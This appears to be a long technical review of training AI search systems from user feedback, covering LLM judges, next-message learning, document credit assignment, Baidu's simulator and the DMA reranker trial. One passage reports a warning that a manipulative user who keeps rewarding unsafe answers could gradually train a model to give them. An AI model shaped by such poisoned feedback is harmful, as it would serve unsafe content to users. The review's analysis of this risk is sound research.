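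The model's verdicts on the real complaints were also unreliable. In samples checked by people, the model's agreement with them (kappa) was 0.81 in the controlled test but only 0.24 on the 63 real cases they could assess. This weakens the 34% figure, because those verdicts determined which cases counted as corrections that the judge had missed. The judge chose the revision with feedback in about 73 of the 215 cases. If 70 of the others weren't real corrections, the judge would have been right about half the time, which is poor but much better than 34%. The controlled result of 54.6% is the more trustworthy estimate for the larger model.

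The two teams also tested different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues first used a model to remove complaints that expressed a personal preference, and it kept only the 47.9% it classified as relevant to anyone else asking the same question. Liu and colleagues did not remove the other complaints. Feedback could therefore be harmful unfiltered but useful after filtering. The reply also tests only revisions, so it is still unclear whether models learn more from feedback than the training results suggested.

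Some earlier evidence supports the claim that judges need to be told what the user wanted. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often chose an ordinary answer over one written for the user's stated wishes, but chose the tailored answer more often when given those wishes as a checklist. This test is partly circular, since the same wishes had guided the writing of the tailored answer. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with a reward model on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Rewrites that used the user's complaint beat rewrites from scratch only 19% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request. When it was also given the complaint, they won 48% of the time, still slightly less than half.

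An operator of AI search can avoid some of this by testing facts directly. It is much easier to check whether a revised answer gives the date in the official announcement than to judge which of two long answers is better.

### Learning from the next message directly

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses neither labelled feedback nor a reward model. It relies on a language model's ability, given the user's reply, to often identify what was wrong with its answer.

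The model first writes an answer and the user responds. The researchers then give the model the original request again, this time with the user's later message as guidance, and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer. The training signal for a token is

ln(probability with the user's reply / probability without it)

Suppose the system answered "15 July in Padua" and the user replied "No, it's the 13th". The signals might look like this (the probabilities are invented).

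| Token | Without the reply | With the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| July | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Padua | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.05 |

Training makes tokens with negative signals less likely and those with positive signals more likely, so it makes the wrong day less likely without changing the month. A vote would have applied to the whole answer. When the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing. The researchers prove that this procedure maximises the user's hidden satisfaction under idealised assumptions about users and the model. But that satisfaction, like a vote, can be based on a mistake.

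They trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for containing feedback, and separately on 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (difficult prompts) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
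| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they are relevant to the dispute about judges. A program can check answers on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, so the improvements there don't depend on an LLM judge's ratings. Selecting the conversations clearly helped. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on ArenaHard's difficult prompts, perhaps because it was worse at interpreting users' replies. When the researchers instead trained it to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written many of those answers, and users had often complained about the answers.

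The same method can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries, the adapted model beat the original more than 85% of the time. The same language model simulated the user and judged the results, so this shows that the method can follow a consistent preference but not that real people would like the outcome. The researchers also warn that the method can't distinguish honest replies from manipulative ones. A user who keeps rewarding unsafe answers could gradually train the model to give them.

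### Learning from rewritten answers

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, turn users' complaints into pairs of answers for training. A language model summarises each user's preferences from their past conversations in a *persona*, such as someone who likes numbers and concrete evidence. When the user complains, the model rewrites its answer to address the complaint, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original for a user with that persona. The training method, direct preference optimisation, learns from these pairs without a separate reward model, but the researchers use one beforehand to discard poor pairs and any rewrite that scores below the original.

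A second method covers requests that users did not complain about. The model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them given the persona, and training uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on WildChat and tested it on later conversations from 100 users. An LLM judge simulated each user's preferences and compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made from scratch, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used the users' complaints. Training on rewrites from scratch thus achieved about 14 of the 19.5 points gained, and using the complaints added about six. In a small study, ten people preferred the answers of the model trained with complaints over the untrained model's 72.6% of the time, but that comparison doesn't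 separate the effect of the complaints from the effect of rewriting.

Filtering mattered more than the complaints did. The gain in this kind of test was 23.4 points with the reward model's quality checks and 2.5 points without them. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to low-quality requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradicted what the user had asked for earlier. The result fits the poor WildBench scores that Liu and colleagues got from unfiltered complaints, though the two experiments differ in other ways. A system described as learning from users may therefore owe much of its improvement to a reward model that learned from other people.

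The method also helped with mathematical reasoning. In this case, the simulated users had no personas and pointed out factual or logical errors in the steps without giving the right answer. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

### Corrections for everyone and tastes of one person

When a user corrects a conference date by writing "It opens on the 13th, not the 15th", the correction should improve the answer for anyone who asks about the conference, but a request such as "Make it shorter" may improve it only for the person who wrote it. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to give everyone vegan recipes would be wrongly applying one user's requirement to all users.

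The filter in their study asks a language model whether a complaint identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing information that anyone would need. People who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1%, rejected 7.3% and couldn't assess the rest. By this standard, slightly more than half of real complaints shouldn't change the answers other users get.

When Jin and colleagues summarised the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, 36.0% seemed to want concise answers and 49.9% expansive ones. A shared model that learned from every request for brevity would please the smaller group at the expense of the larger. A persona or a separately adapted model can store each user's preferences instead. Using personas when answering made the trained models fit users' preferences better but follow their instructions slightly less well.

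Users are sometimes wrong, so an operator needs to check a factual correction before using it to change answers for everyone. If a user says that a conference opens on the 13th, for example, the operator can check the official announcement. The operator has no similar source for checking a user's complaint that an answer was too long.

Some follow-up messages become useful to others only when many people send them. If one person asks for the SIGIR dates and then writes "I meant the submission deadline", the reply shows what that person wanted. But if half of the users who ask this send the same reply, the system should probably give both the conference dates and the submission deadline from the start. A filter that examines one message at a time would reject each of these replies as personal and miss the pattern.

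## Tracing a verdict on the answer back to the documents

A user who replies "No, it's the 13th" has identified an error in the answer but not its cause. Before an operator can use that reply, or a thumbs-down, to train the retriever or reranker, someone has to work out which part of the system went wrong, a problem engineers call credit assignment.

### One thumbs-down, four possible causes

Suppose a system answers that SIGIR 2025 opens on 15 July, and the user votes the answer down. At least four faults could have led to that answer.

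| Fault | What happened | What needs to change |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sub-query | The system searched for "SIGIR dates" without the year and found another year's conference | Query decomposition |
| Missing document | The sub-query was good, but the retriever didn't return the official announcement, so the model guessed | Retriever |
| Unreliable document | A travel blog with the wrong date reached the context, and the model followed it | Reranker |
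| Writing error | The model had the announcement but copied the date of a later session | Answer writer |

The vote looks the same in all four cases. Assuming the most common fault doesn't work well either, because which fault is most common varies with the questions and the model. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorted 200 errors made by a research system. Failed retrieval caused 32.5% of them, misjudged evidence 24.5%, and bad sub-queries 9%. On one collection of trivia questions, failed retrieval caused 47% of the errors.

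*VELD-QA* (2026) tested models on long documents, giving them either exactly the right pages or three retrieved pages. When the three included every page needed, GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models scored only 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points lower than with exactly the right pages. When a needed page was missing, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when it received every needed page. In most such errors by the Gemini models, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A thumbs-down is therefore stronger evidence of a retrieval failure with some language models than with others, and an operator who replaces the model has to relearn what the votes mean.

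Systems that search in several rounds are harder to diagnose, because an early mistake changes the later searches. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps, let the system continue, and tested whether diagnostic methods could find the faulty step. In one test, they altered a single fact in an otherwise relevant document at the second step, and 51 of the final answers were wrong. A language model that read the log named the right step in 49% of these cases. Redoing one search at a time, with the other steps held fixed, found it in 59%, which was not significantly better. Redoing a search and every step after it found the faulty step in only 14%, probably because restarting from step one also removed the fault at step two. All these methods were given the correct answer, which an operator rarely has.

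### Why blaming every document misleads the reranker

In the example of the unreliable blog, the context might also have held the official announcement and a news article that gives no date. The simplest way to use the thumbs-down is to label all three documents irrelevant. The training penalty for that label is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is again the reranker's estimate of relevance.

| Document | Opening date given | Reranker's estimate | Penalty |
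|---|---|---|---|
| Official announcement | 13 July | 0.8 | 1.61 |
| News article | None | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Travel blog | 15 July | 0.4 | 0.51 |

Labelling every document irrelevant after a thumbs-down penalises the best document most, because the reranker gave it the highest probability of being relevant. With the usual logistic output, training pushes the announcement's score down twice as hard as the blog's. After a thumbs-up, labelling every document relevant would reward the 2023 proceedings just for being in the context.

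More votes can correct this if the documents appear in different combinations, since users would also approve answers that used the announcement without the blog. But a rare query may bring in only one vote, and more votes can't separate two pages that always appear together. In DMA, Bai and colleagues train a reward model on whole lists of documents, which avoids using such votes to label single documents.

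### Removing one document at a time

A more careful method is to remove a document, generate the answer again and see what changes. If *v* is the quality of the answer from a given set of documents, then

contribution of *d* = *v*(all documents) − *v*(all documents except *d*)

Let *v* be 1 for the right date and 0 for a wrong one. Without the blog, the system answers 13 July, so the blog's contribution is 0 − 1 = −1. Without the news article or the announcement, it still answers 15 July, so each of those contributes 0. The method correctly identifies the blog as the source of the error, but it gives the announcement no credit, because the system had chosen the blog's date over the announcement's. It also tests only the documents that are present, so if the announcement had been missing from the start, removing other documents would not have corrected the date.

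*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) applied the method to 200 questions that require combining facts from more than one article. Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, answered 58.5% correctly from five passages. Removing one important passage lowered its accuracy to 28.5%, while adding a second copy of that passage had no effect. Removing an average passage would lower accuracy less, because Jain and Vedam chose, where possible, a passage that the model had cited and that the benchmark listed as necessary.

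Each removal requires a new answer, so explaining one vote with 20 documents in the context takes 20 extra answers. The user voted only on the original, so the others have to be scored another way. Language models can do this, but their scores can be erratic. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reports two answers with the same meaning that received average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 from a model. *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) avoids scoring quality by measuring how likely the model is to write its original answer from fewer documents. This identifies the documents that led to the answer, and the user's vote can then determine whether they deserve credit or blame.

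### Documents that duplicate or depend on one another

Removing one document at a time also misjudges documents that overlap. If two blogs give the wrong date, 15 July, the answer can stay wrong when either is removed, so both appear harmless. The method gives too much credit when documents are useful only together. Suppose the user wants a hotel near the conference. One page gives SIGIR's venue as the city's congress centre, and another lists hotels near the congress centre without mentioning SIGIR. Removing either page ruins the answer, so each gets full credit for it.

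*Shapley values*, a method from game theory, divide the credit more evenly. A document's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every possible order of adding the documents to the context. The table compares the two methods for a pair of documents, A and B, when an answer without either scores 0.

| Relation between A and B | Score with A | Score with B | Score with both | Removal credit for each | Shapley credit for each |
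|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each gives half the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley credits always add up to the value of the answer, but they are the same in all three rows. A reranker therefore can't use them to distinguish two duplicates, one of which it can safely drop, from two documents that depend on each other, both of which it must keep. To choose a short list well, it also needs information about how the documents interact.

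Such interactions occur in practice. For each of 51 questions, Jain and Vedam removed two supporting passages, separately and together. Removing either passage lowered the answers' overlap with the correct ones by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing both lowered it by 0.49. On seven of the questions, removing either passage alone did not change the answer, but removing both made it fail.

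Exact Shapley values require scoring every subset of the documents, which means 1,024 subsets for ten documents and more than a million for 20. Nematov and colleagues found that a sample of 100 subsets was nearly as good for ten documents. With the Mistral model, exact Shapley values identified on average 80% of the two documents whose joint removal mattered most, compared with 79% for an approximation from 100 subsets and 57% for removing one document at a time. When one document was needed to make sense of another, all the methods gave most of the credit to the document containing the final answer and too little to the one that led to it. Of two duplicates, the one placed first got more credit.

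Patel and colleagues reduce the computation by not generating new answers. They wanted a fair way to pay publishers, but a reranker could learn from the same scores. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. Only the best source counts towards the value of a point, which makes the Shapley values easy to calculate. If the announcement supports the date with a score of 1.0 and the news article with 0.6, they share the first 0.6 equally and the announcement gets the remaining 0.4, for totals of 0.7 and 0.3. On one set of questions with six sources each, this method used 5.4% of the text processing that exact Shapley values needed and agreed well with human labels. It is less suited to points that two documents establish only together, because those have no single best source.

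### Baidu's simulator

Baidu goes further by using models to judge the answer as well as to trace that verdict back to the documents. Zhong, Cai and colleagues describe the company's "posterior-optimization simulator" in *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (September 2026). They turned to models because real feedback on AI search is, in their words, "sparse, delayed, and only weakly attributable" to earlier decisions.

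The simulator first splits a finished answer into claims it can check separately. For the Padua answer, these would include the venue and the opening date. For each claim, it then writes a search query, retrieves outside evidence, and marks the claim as corroborated, contradicted or unresolved.

The simulator then gives the answer up to three scores. The first measures how well the answer meets the need expressed in the query, and the second measures how accurate its claims are. The third, used only for questions that call for several perspectives, measures how well the answer covers them. The simulator keeps the scores separate so that a thorough discussion can't make up for a false claim.

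If any required score is too low, the simulator searches again. It writes a new query aimed at the gap, such as "SIGIR 2025 official dates", adds what it finds to the context, rewrites the answer and repeats the evaluation. A record of earlier attempts helps it avoid repeating searches. It stops when the answer passes, when it can find nothing more to fix, or when it reaches a limit on attempts. It then keeps the best version, which may not be the latest.

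The simulator assesses the documents behind an answer, including those added during the corrections, only after the answer passes. A model labels each document from 0 (no contribution) to 4 (critical contribution). The label depends on whether the answer can be traced to the document, whether other documents supply the same information, and whether the document adds a distinct viewpoint. The model repeats its judgement with the documents in several random orders to limit the effect of position, and a further comparison settles disagreements. In the Padua case, the announcement might get a 4, the news article a 1 and the blog a 0.

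This procedure repairs the answer without showing which of the four faults caused the error, because a new search can make up for either a bad sub-query or a missing document. The labels have no negative values, so a blog that misled the first draft can get the same 0 as a page that made no difference. A query whose answer never passes produces no labels, even though the system may have the most to learn from such queries.

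The labels are also only a model's estimates of how much each document contributed, and they weren't tested by removing documents to see whether the answer changed. A document can support a sentence without having influenced it. Jain and Vedam cite a study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations pointed to documents that the model hadn't really relied on. This difference between support and influence matters less for a reranker than for an explanation of the answer, because a document that supports a correct claim is worth retrieving whether or not the model used it this time.

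### What Baidu measured

Zhong and colleagues compared learning from answer-level feedback of this kind with the earlier practice of learning from clicks on individual pages.

| Measure | Judge | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that help with the answer and pass checks for reliability | Language model | +1.6 points |
| Queries with a usable set of documents | Language model | +2.3 points |
| Queries with a high-quality set of documents | Language model | +3.1 points |
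| Answers that pass | Language model | +4.2 points |
| Net gain in direct comparisons of answers | Human annotators | +4.8% |

A set of documents is usable if at least 80% of them count as helpful and reliable, after discounting duplicates and documents contradicted by better evidence. It is high-quality if all of them count and at least one is strongly helpful. An answer passes if it doesn't clearly fail any of five criteria, including factual correctness and completeness. The net gain is the share of comparisons the new system won minus the share it lost, so a net gain of 4.8% could mean that it won 20% and lost 15.2%.

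The human evaluation is the most convincing result because the annotators didn't know which system had written each answer and saw the answers in random order. Only one of the ten upgrades Baidu tested, which extracts the useful passages from each document, had a larger net gain. The model-judged results are weaker evidence because the judge's criteria overlap heavily with the simulator's. A system trained to meet one model's criteria for a factual and complete answer should do well when another model applies much the same criteria.

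The paper reports only changes, without the number of queries, the starting levels or any margin of error, so readers can't tell how much of a 1.6-point gain might be due to chance. It describes the experiments as "online", but none of the five measures comes from users' votes or behaviour. Baidu compared the simulator with clicks on pages, which are a poor guide to documents that users never open, but not with real votes traced back to documents in the same way. The result is therefore a reason to prefer the simulator to clicks, but it doesn't show that model judgements are better than users' verdicts.

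Checking claims by searching can fail when many pages repeat the same unsupported claim. In one failure the paper reports, someone asked what the Chinese education adviser Zhang Xuefeng thought of Wuyi University, and many web pages attributed the same opinion to him without any verifiable source. Because the pages seemed to confirm one another, Baidu's claim checker could accept the false claim as verified. This happened while the system was selecting documents, but the simulator checks finished answers in much the same way, so it could pass an answer that repeats the false claim and then credit the pages that spread it. Repetition can also mislead the model that writes the answer. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrases of one claim changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of diverse documents did.

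### Asking users to correct each stage

Dai and colleagues instead propose asking the user where the search went wrong. In their design, NExT-Search, a "user debug mode" lets someone planning the Padua trip delete the sub-query about sightseeing, add one about registration, and move the question about dates ahead of the one about flights. The user can also restrict the results to the conference's website or correct a sentence in the answer. The system reruns every later stage after each change.

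Each correction belongs to a known stage, so it can train that stage directly. The original and revised sub-queries form a pair for training query decomposition, marks on documents train the retriever and reranker, and edits to the text train the answer writer. If a rerun with an added sub-query corrects the answer, the missing sub-query was probably the cause of the error, and the user has in effect run an experiment like those of Pothuru and colleagues.

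Few people will want to do this work, so Dai and colleagues propose a "shadow user", a model that learns a person's preferences from past behaviour and suggests corrections for them to confirm. As the model improves, it could make more corrections without confirmation. They also suggest a "feedback store" where people sell their debugging steps as templates for others with similar searches. Payment could depend on sales, views, downloads or successful searches. Paying for views would reward popular templates whether or not they improved the results.

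Dai and colleagues only propose all of this. They built no system and ran no experiment, citing a lack of public data. Users are also better able to correct some stages than others. The traveller knows whether sightseeing matters but may not notice a wrong date, which is also a problem with votes.

Some evidence suggests that people want to intervene while a search is running. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) concerns systems that search for a long time and then write a report. Participants in its study could see a search going off course but had to wait for it to finish before objecting. One said, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path". *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) presents an interface that lets people redirect such a search and choose which queries and sources to prioritise. *DRACULA* (2026) collects people's opinions on the individual actions they want a research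 system to take. It argues that researchers who infer such opinions from a verdict on the final report are guessing at something users never confirmed. The same objection applies to Baidu's document labels, where even the verdict on the answer comes from a model.

### A model in the user's place

Tests outside AI search show how simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people, and got more positive feedback from them. An operator who relied on simulated users would probably underestimate how often searches go wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large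 gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing. Combining simulators that behaved differently narrowed it somewhat.

Training simulators on real conversations may help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators that Naous and colleagues trained this way. Assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic simulated users, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden.

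A simulator may also use knowledge that a real user lacks. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and compared users' next messages with those simulators wrote at the same point. The real users' objections depended on whether the assistant had challenged or endorsed an opinion they had stated. The main GPT simulator responded much less to this difference and often just repeated its request. Its objections depended far more on whether the assistant was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to express. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users, and instructions that limited the main simulator's knowledge also helped.

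This extra knowledge is partly an advantage for AI search. A simulated traveller might reject 15 July because the model behind it knows the right date. A checker with access to the official announcement can also catch errors that users miss, without having to behave like a person. But it can still miss the same things as the model that wrote the answer.

The user's knowledge of their own purpose is harder to replace. Baidu's simulator scores whether an answer meets the need "expressed by the query". If a user asks for the SIGIR dates but wants the submission deadline, an answer with the correct conference dates would still pass, and only the user could have pointed out that it answered a different question. The documents behind that answer would then get high labels, and the reranker would learn to retrieve more like them.

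## Training one reranker on feedback from all three levels

Bai and colleagues published Dynamic Memory Alignment (DMA) in November 2025. DMA learns from users, whereas Baidu's simulator uses models to judge an answer and label the documents behind it. DMA trains a separate model on each level of feedback, then merges the results into one fast reranker. The "memory" is the language model's context. DMA changes which documents enter that context but doesn't change the retriever or the model that writes the answer.

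The group's earlier system, *Pistis-RAG* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2024), used only one level of feedback. It treated copying, regenerating and disliking as judgments of the whole list of retrieved material. The group had to simulate users, so on multiple-choice tests they counted a correct answer as a copy, a wrong one as a regeneration and a missing one as a dislike. Training on this simulated feedback raised accuracy from 49.6% to 52.6% on an English test and from 77.9% to 83.4% on a Chinese one.

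| Level | What DMA records | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Document | A query, a document, and whether the user found it useful | A scorer for single documents |
| List | A query, a list, and one score for the list | The starting version of a ranking policy |
| Response | A query, two lists, and which list's answer the user preferred | A reward model, which then tunes the ranking policy |

### Votes on single documents

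The document scorer estimates the probability *p* that a document is useful. Its training loss is the penalty for document labels described earlier, with a weight for how far each vote can be trusted:

loss = (1 / Z) × Σ *c* × [−*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 for a useful document and 0 for a useless one, *c* is a confidence between 0 and 1, and Z is the sum of the confidences. Bai and colleagues set the confidence from agreement between votes or from rules of thumb about reliability.

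Suppose several users marked the official SIGIR announcement as useful, so its label has a confidence of 1, and the scorer gives it a 0.8 probability of being useful. One user marked the 2023 proceedings as useless, so that label has a confidence of 0.5, and the scorer gives the proceedings a 0.4 probability of being useful. The two penalties are 0.22 and 0.51, and the loss is (0.22 + 0.5 × 0.51) / 1.5 = 0.32. Without the weights it would be 0.37. The weights reduce the effect of the less certain label on the scorer.

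### One verdict spread over a list

When a user copies an answer, regenerates it or votes on it, DMA records a single score *S* for the list of documents behind it. The ranking model needs a target for each document, so Bai and colleagues divide the verdict by position:

target for document *j* = e^(*S* × δ*j*) / (sum of the same term over the whole list)

The decay factor δ*j* gets smaller further down the list. The model's scores become shares in the same way, by taking e^score for each document and dividing by the total. The ListNet loss is the cross-entropy between the targets and these shares, and it is lowest when the two match.

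The paper gives no values for the scores or the decay. The table uses decay factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, with a score of 1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one.

| Position | Document | Decay | Target after a good answer | Target after a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Official announcement | 1 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 2 | News article | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 2023 proceedings | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

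The formula trains the reranker to keep the existing order after a good answer and reverse it after a bad one. If the language model misread the date in the announcement and the user downvoted the answer, training would demote the only document with the right date and promote the old proceedings. The formula avoids the problem of credit assignment by using each document's position instead of evidence about which document caused the error.

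As with labels on single documents, more votes can correct some of these mistakes. But a misleading blog that usually sits in third place gets a *higher* target each time it makes an answer worse. If users like half the answers from a list, the average targets are 0.35, 0.32 and 0.34, and the model learns almost nothing about the order from them.

The targets always add up to 1, so they can't show that all three documents were bad. *RankFormer* (Buyl, Missault and Sondag, 2023) identified this limitation in ranking losses that compare items only within a list. Its model has one output that ranks the items and another that predicts the quality of the whole list, so a list that nobody clicked can lower the predicted quality without forcing any item up or down the ranking. Pistis-RAG used this design, but DMA's list loss again divides the feedback among the documents.

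### Does position show which document mattered?

The decay assumes that documents near the top did more to shape the answer. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested how much position matters to four language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In its first test, which placed one relevant passage among four harmless ones, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came first, 79.0% when it came second and 82.7% when it came last. Its accuracy followed a shallow U shape, whereas DMA's decay falls steadily.

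They then used the passages that real retrieval systems returned and tried several orders, including the original ranking, its reverse and two designed to suit the model's preferred positions. None did significantly better or worse than a random order.

Part of the explanation partly supports DMA's rule. Passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer can mislead a model, and Cuconasu and colleagues found that these mostly appear near the top, because good retrievers also rank them highly. Documents near the top may therefore deserve more of both the blame for bad answers and the credit for good ones. But a rule based on position can't distinguish helpful passages from misleading ones when both appear near the top.

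It is also unclear whether DMA used this rule, because Bai and colleagues describe their data and their loss differently. In the data, each document in a list has its own target, based on what the user did with it, and its own inverse propensity weight to correct for exposure. In the loss, the whole list has one score, which the decay divides, and there is no propensity weight. In the example above, a user who opened the announcement and then disliked the answer might raise the announcement's target under the first description but would lower it under the second. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so another team couldn't reproduce this stage with confidence.

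### Comparing two lists through their answers

For response-level feedback, the system writes two answers to the same query from two different lists, and the user picks the better one. A reward model then learns to score the *lists*, using the Bradley-Terry formula introduced earlier for answers.

If users usually prefer answers written from the list containing the announcement over answers written from the list containing the travel blog, the reward model learns to score the first list higher. This doesn't require identifying which document in the list made the answer better.

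This only works if the documents caused the difference between the answers. Bai and colleagues therefore keep the language model, prompt, temperature (which controls how random the wording is) and random seed the same within each pair. For some pairs, they also swap the order of the lists to reduce order effects. A single comparison may still reflect lucky phrasing, because a small change in the context can lead a language model to phrase the whole answer differently, even with the same seed.

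Of DMA's three kinds of training data, these pairs give the best evidence about whole lists, but they are likely to be scarce, since someone has to read two answers to make each comparison. Bai and colleagues don't report how many comparisons they collected. They acknowledge that a score for a whole list may miss fine factual details.

### Tuning the order with the reward model

The ranking policy uses a Plackett-Luce model, which builds an order by choosing one document at a time. Each document has a score *g*, and at every step

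P(document comes next) = e^*g* / (sum of e^*g* over the documents still left)

Suppose the announcement scores 2, the news article 1 and the proceedings 0. The announcement has a 67% chance of coming first. If it does, the news article has a 73% chance of coming second, so the policy produces that complete order 49% of the time. Other orders also occur, so the system can test whether they earn a higher reward. The system draws each order with the right probability by adding a kind of random noise called Gumbel noise to each score and sorting the documents by the result.

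The top few documents in that order form the list that would go into the context, and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes orders with better-than-expected rewards more likely. If ρ is an order's new probability divided by its old one, and A is how far its reward exceeded expectations, PPO maximises the average of

the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

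The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, raising the probability of a successful order from 49% brings no further gain past about 58%. The penalty for drifting from the previous policy also limits each update.

The reward model can learn that two documents work well together or repeat each other, but the policy can't make full use of this because its formula scores each document using only the query and the document itself. If two pages both give the conference dates and a third gives the venue, the best list of two contains the venue page and one of the two date pages. The policy can't represent "either date page, but not both" because it can only raise or lower each page's score, and two near-identical pages will probably end up with similar scores.

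### A fast copy of the slow models

Running these models for every search would take too long, so DMA trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate them. This is called distillation. The student consists of 10,000 decision trees that together give each document a score. Its target combines the document scorer's output *f* with the ranking policy's score *g*:

target = α × σ(*f*) + (1 − α) × σ(*g*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

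The mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers tuned it on held-out logs. The student learns with a Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows more slowly for large ones, so a few odd targets don't dominate training. The student's median time to score a list is under 10 milliseconds.

The mixture has a flaw, at least as written. The ranking policy depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every *g* leaves its order unchanged but changes the targets a great deal. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become targets of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, while scores of 7, 6 and 5 become 0.999, 0.998 and 0.993. The second set is nearly tied, so the document scorer would decide the final order almost alone. Bai and colleagues call the targets calibrated probabilities, but none of their training formulas determines the overall level of *g*.

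They also describe the student's inputs inconsistently. In one place, the student uses only ordinary retrieval features and none from a language model. In another, it takes the larger models' outputs as inputs, which would mean running those models for every search and losing much of the speed.

DMA repeats the whole process after collecting about 500 new pieces of feedback that pass a confidence filter. An update takes about ten minutes on eight A800 graphics processors. DMA then runs the new version in the background to check it before users see its results.

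### The randomised trial

Bai and colleagues tested DMA for several months on an assistant at a large telecommunications and cloud provider. They don't name the company, but three of them work at China Mobile. About 37% of the questions concerned technical support, 21% performance and monitoring, and 16% programming interfaces. The system randomly assigned each session to DMA or to BGE-Reranker, a standard reranker that stayed fixed during the test. Both groups used the same retriever and the same language model, Qwen2-72B, to write the answers.

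Satisfaction was 62.11% with the standard reranker and 77.37% with DMA, a difference of 15.26 percentage points. The 95% intervals extend less than half a point either way, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of sessions, but intervals this narrow suggest about 40,000 or more in each group.

Random assignment also makes it likely that DMA caused the difference, but it doesn't show which part of DMA was responsible. BGE-Reranker had learned from general data and DMA from the provider's own traffic, so any reranker trained on telecom questions might have done better than a general one. A more informative control would have been the same reranker trained on labels from annotators or a language model, which requires no users. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026), for example, has a language model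 write criteria for a good set of documents and trains a reranker to meet them. Without such a comparison, the trial doesn't show that DMA needed user feedback to beat a general reranker.

### How a session counted as satisfied

Few users rated their sessions, so Bai and colleagues had Qwen2-72B read each conversation and label it satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. They discarded low-confidence labels and reported the share of the remaining sessions labeled satisfied or neutral.

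Neutral sessions therefore count as successes. The paper's figures would be about the same if the standard reranker had produced 30% satisfied, 32% neutral and 38% dissatisfied sessions and DMA had produced 30%, 47% and 23%, even though the share of satisfied sessions would be equal. The paper doesn't report the three categories separately. It also omits how many sessions the confidence filter removed from each group, which matters if one system left more conversations hard to judge.

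Qwen2-72B, the judge, also wrote the answers. A language model may favour its own writing, but this would raise the scores of both groups, so it can't easily explain the gap between them. The judge's prompt includes the user's messages and the assistant's answers but not the retrieved documents, which is more worrying because the judge can miss the same errors as the user. A reranker that made answers sound more complete without making them more accurate could score well on this measure.

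In DMA's favour, nearly all of its training signal came from users' feedback, so it had little opportunity to learn the judge's preferences. The main exception is the mixing weight, which Bai and colleagues set partly from summaries of whole sessions.

Bai and colleagues also report that the judge agreed with human annotators almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.962. This is surprisingly high, since people agreed with each other much less closely in the studies of follow-up messages. They don't state how many sessions the annotators labelled or whether these included the doubtful ones that the filter removes. The annotators were not the users, so, like the judge, they had to infer satisfaction. The paper also claims a large improvement in engagement but gives no figures for return visits, reading time or votes.

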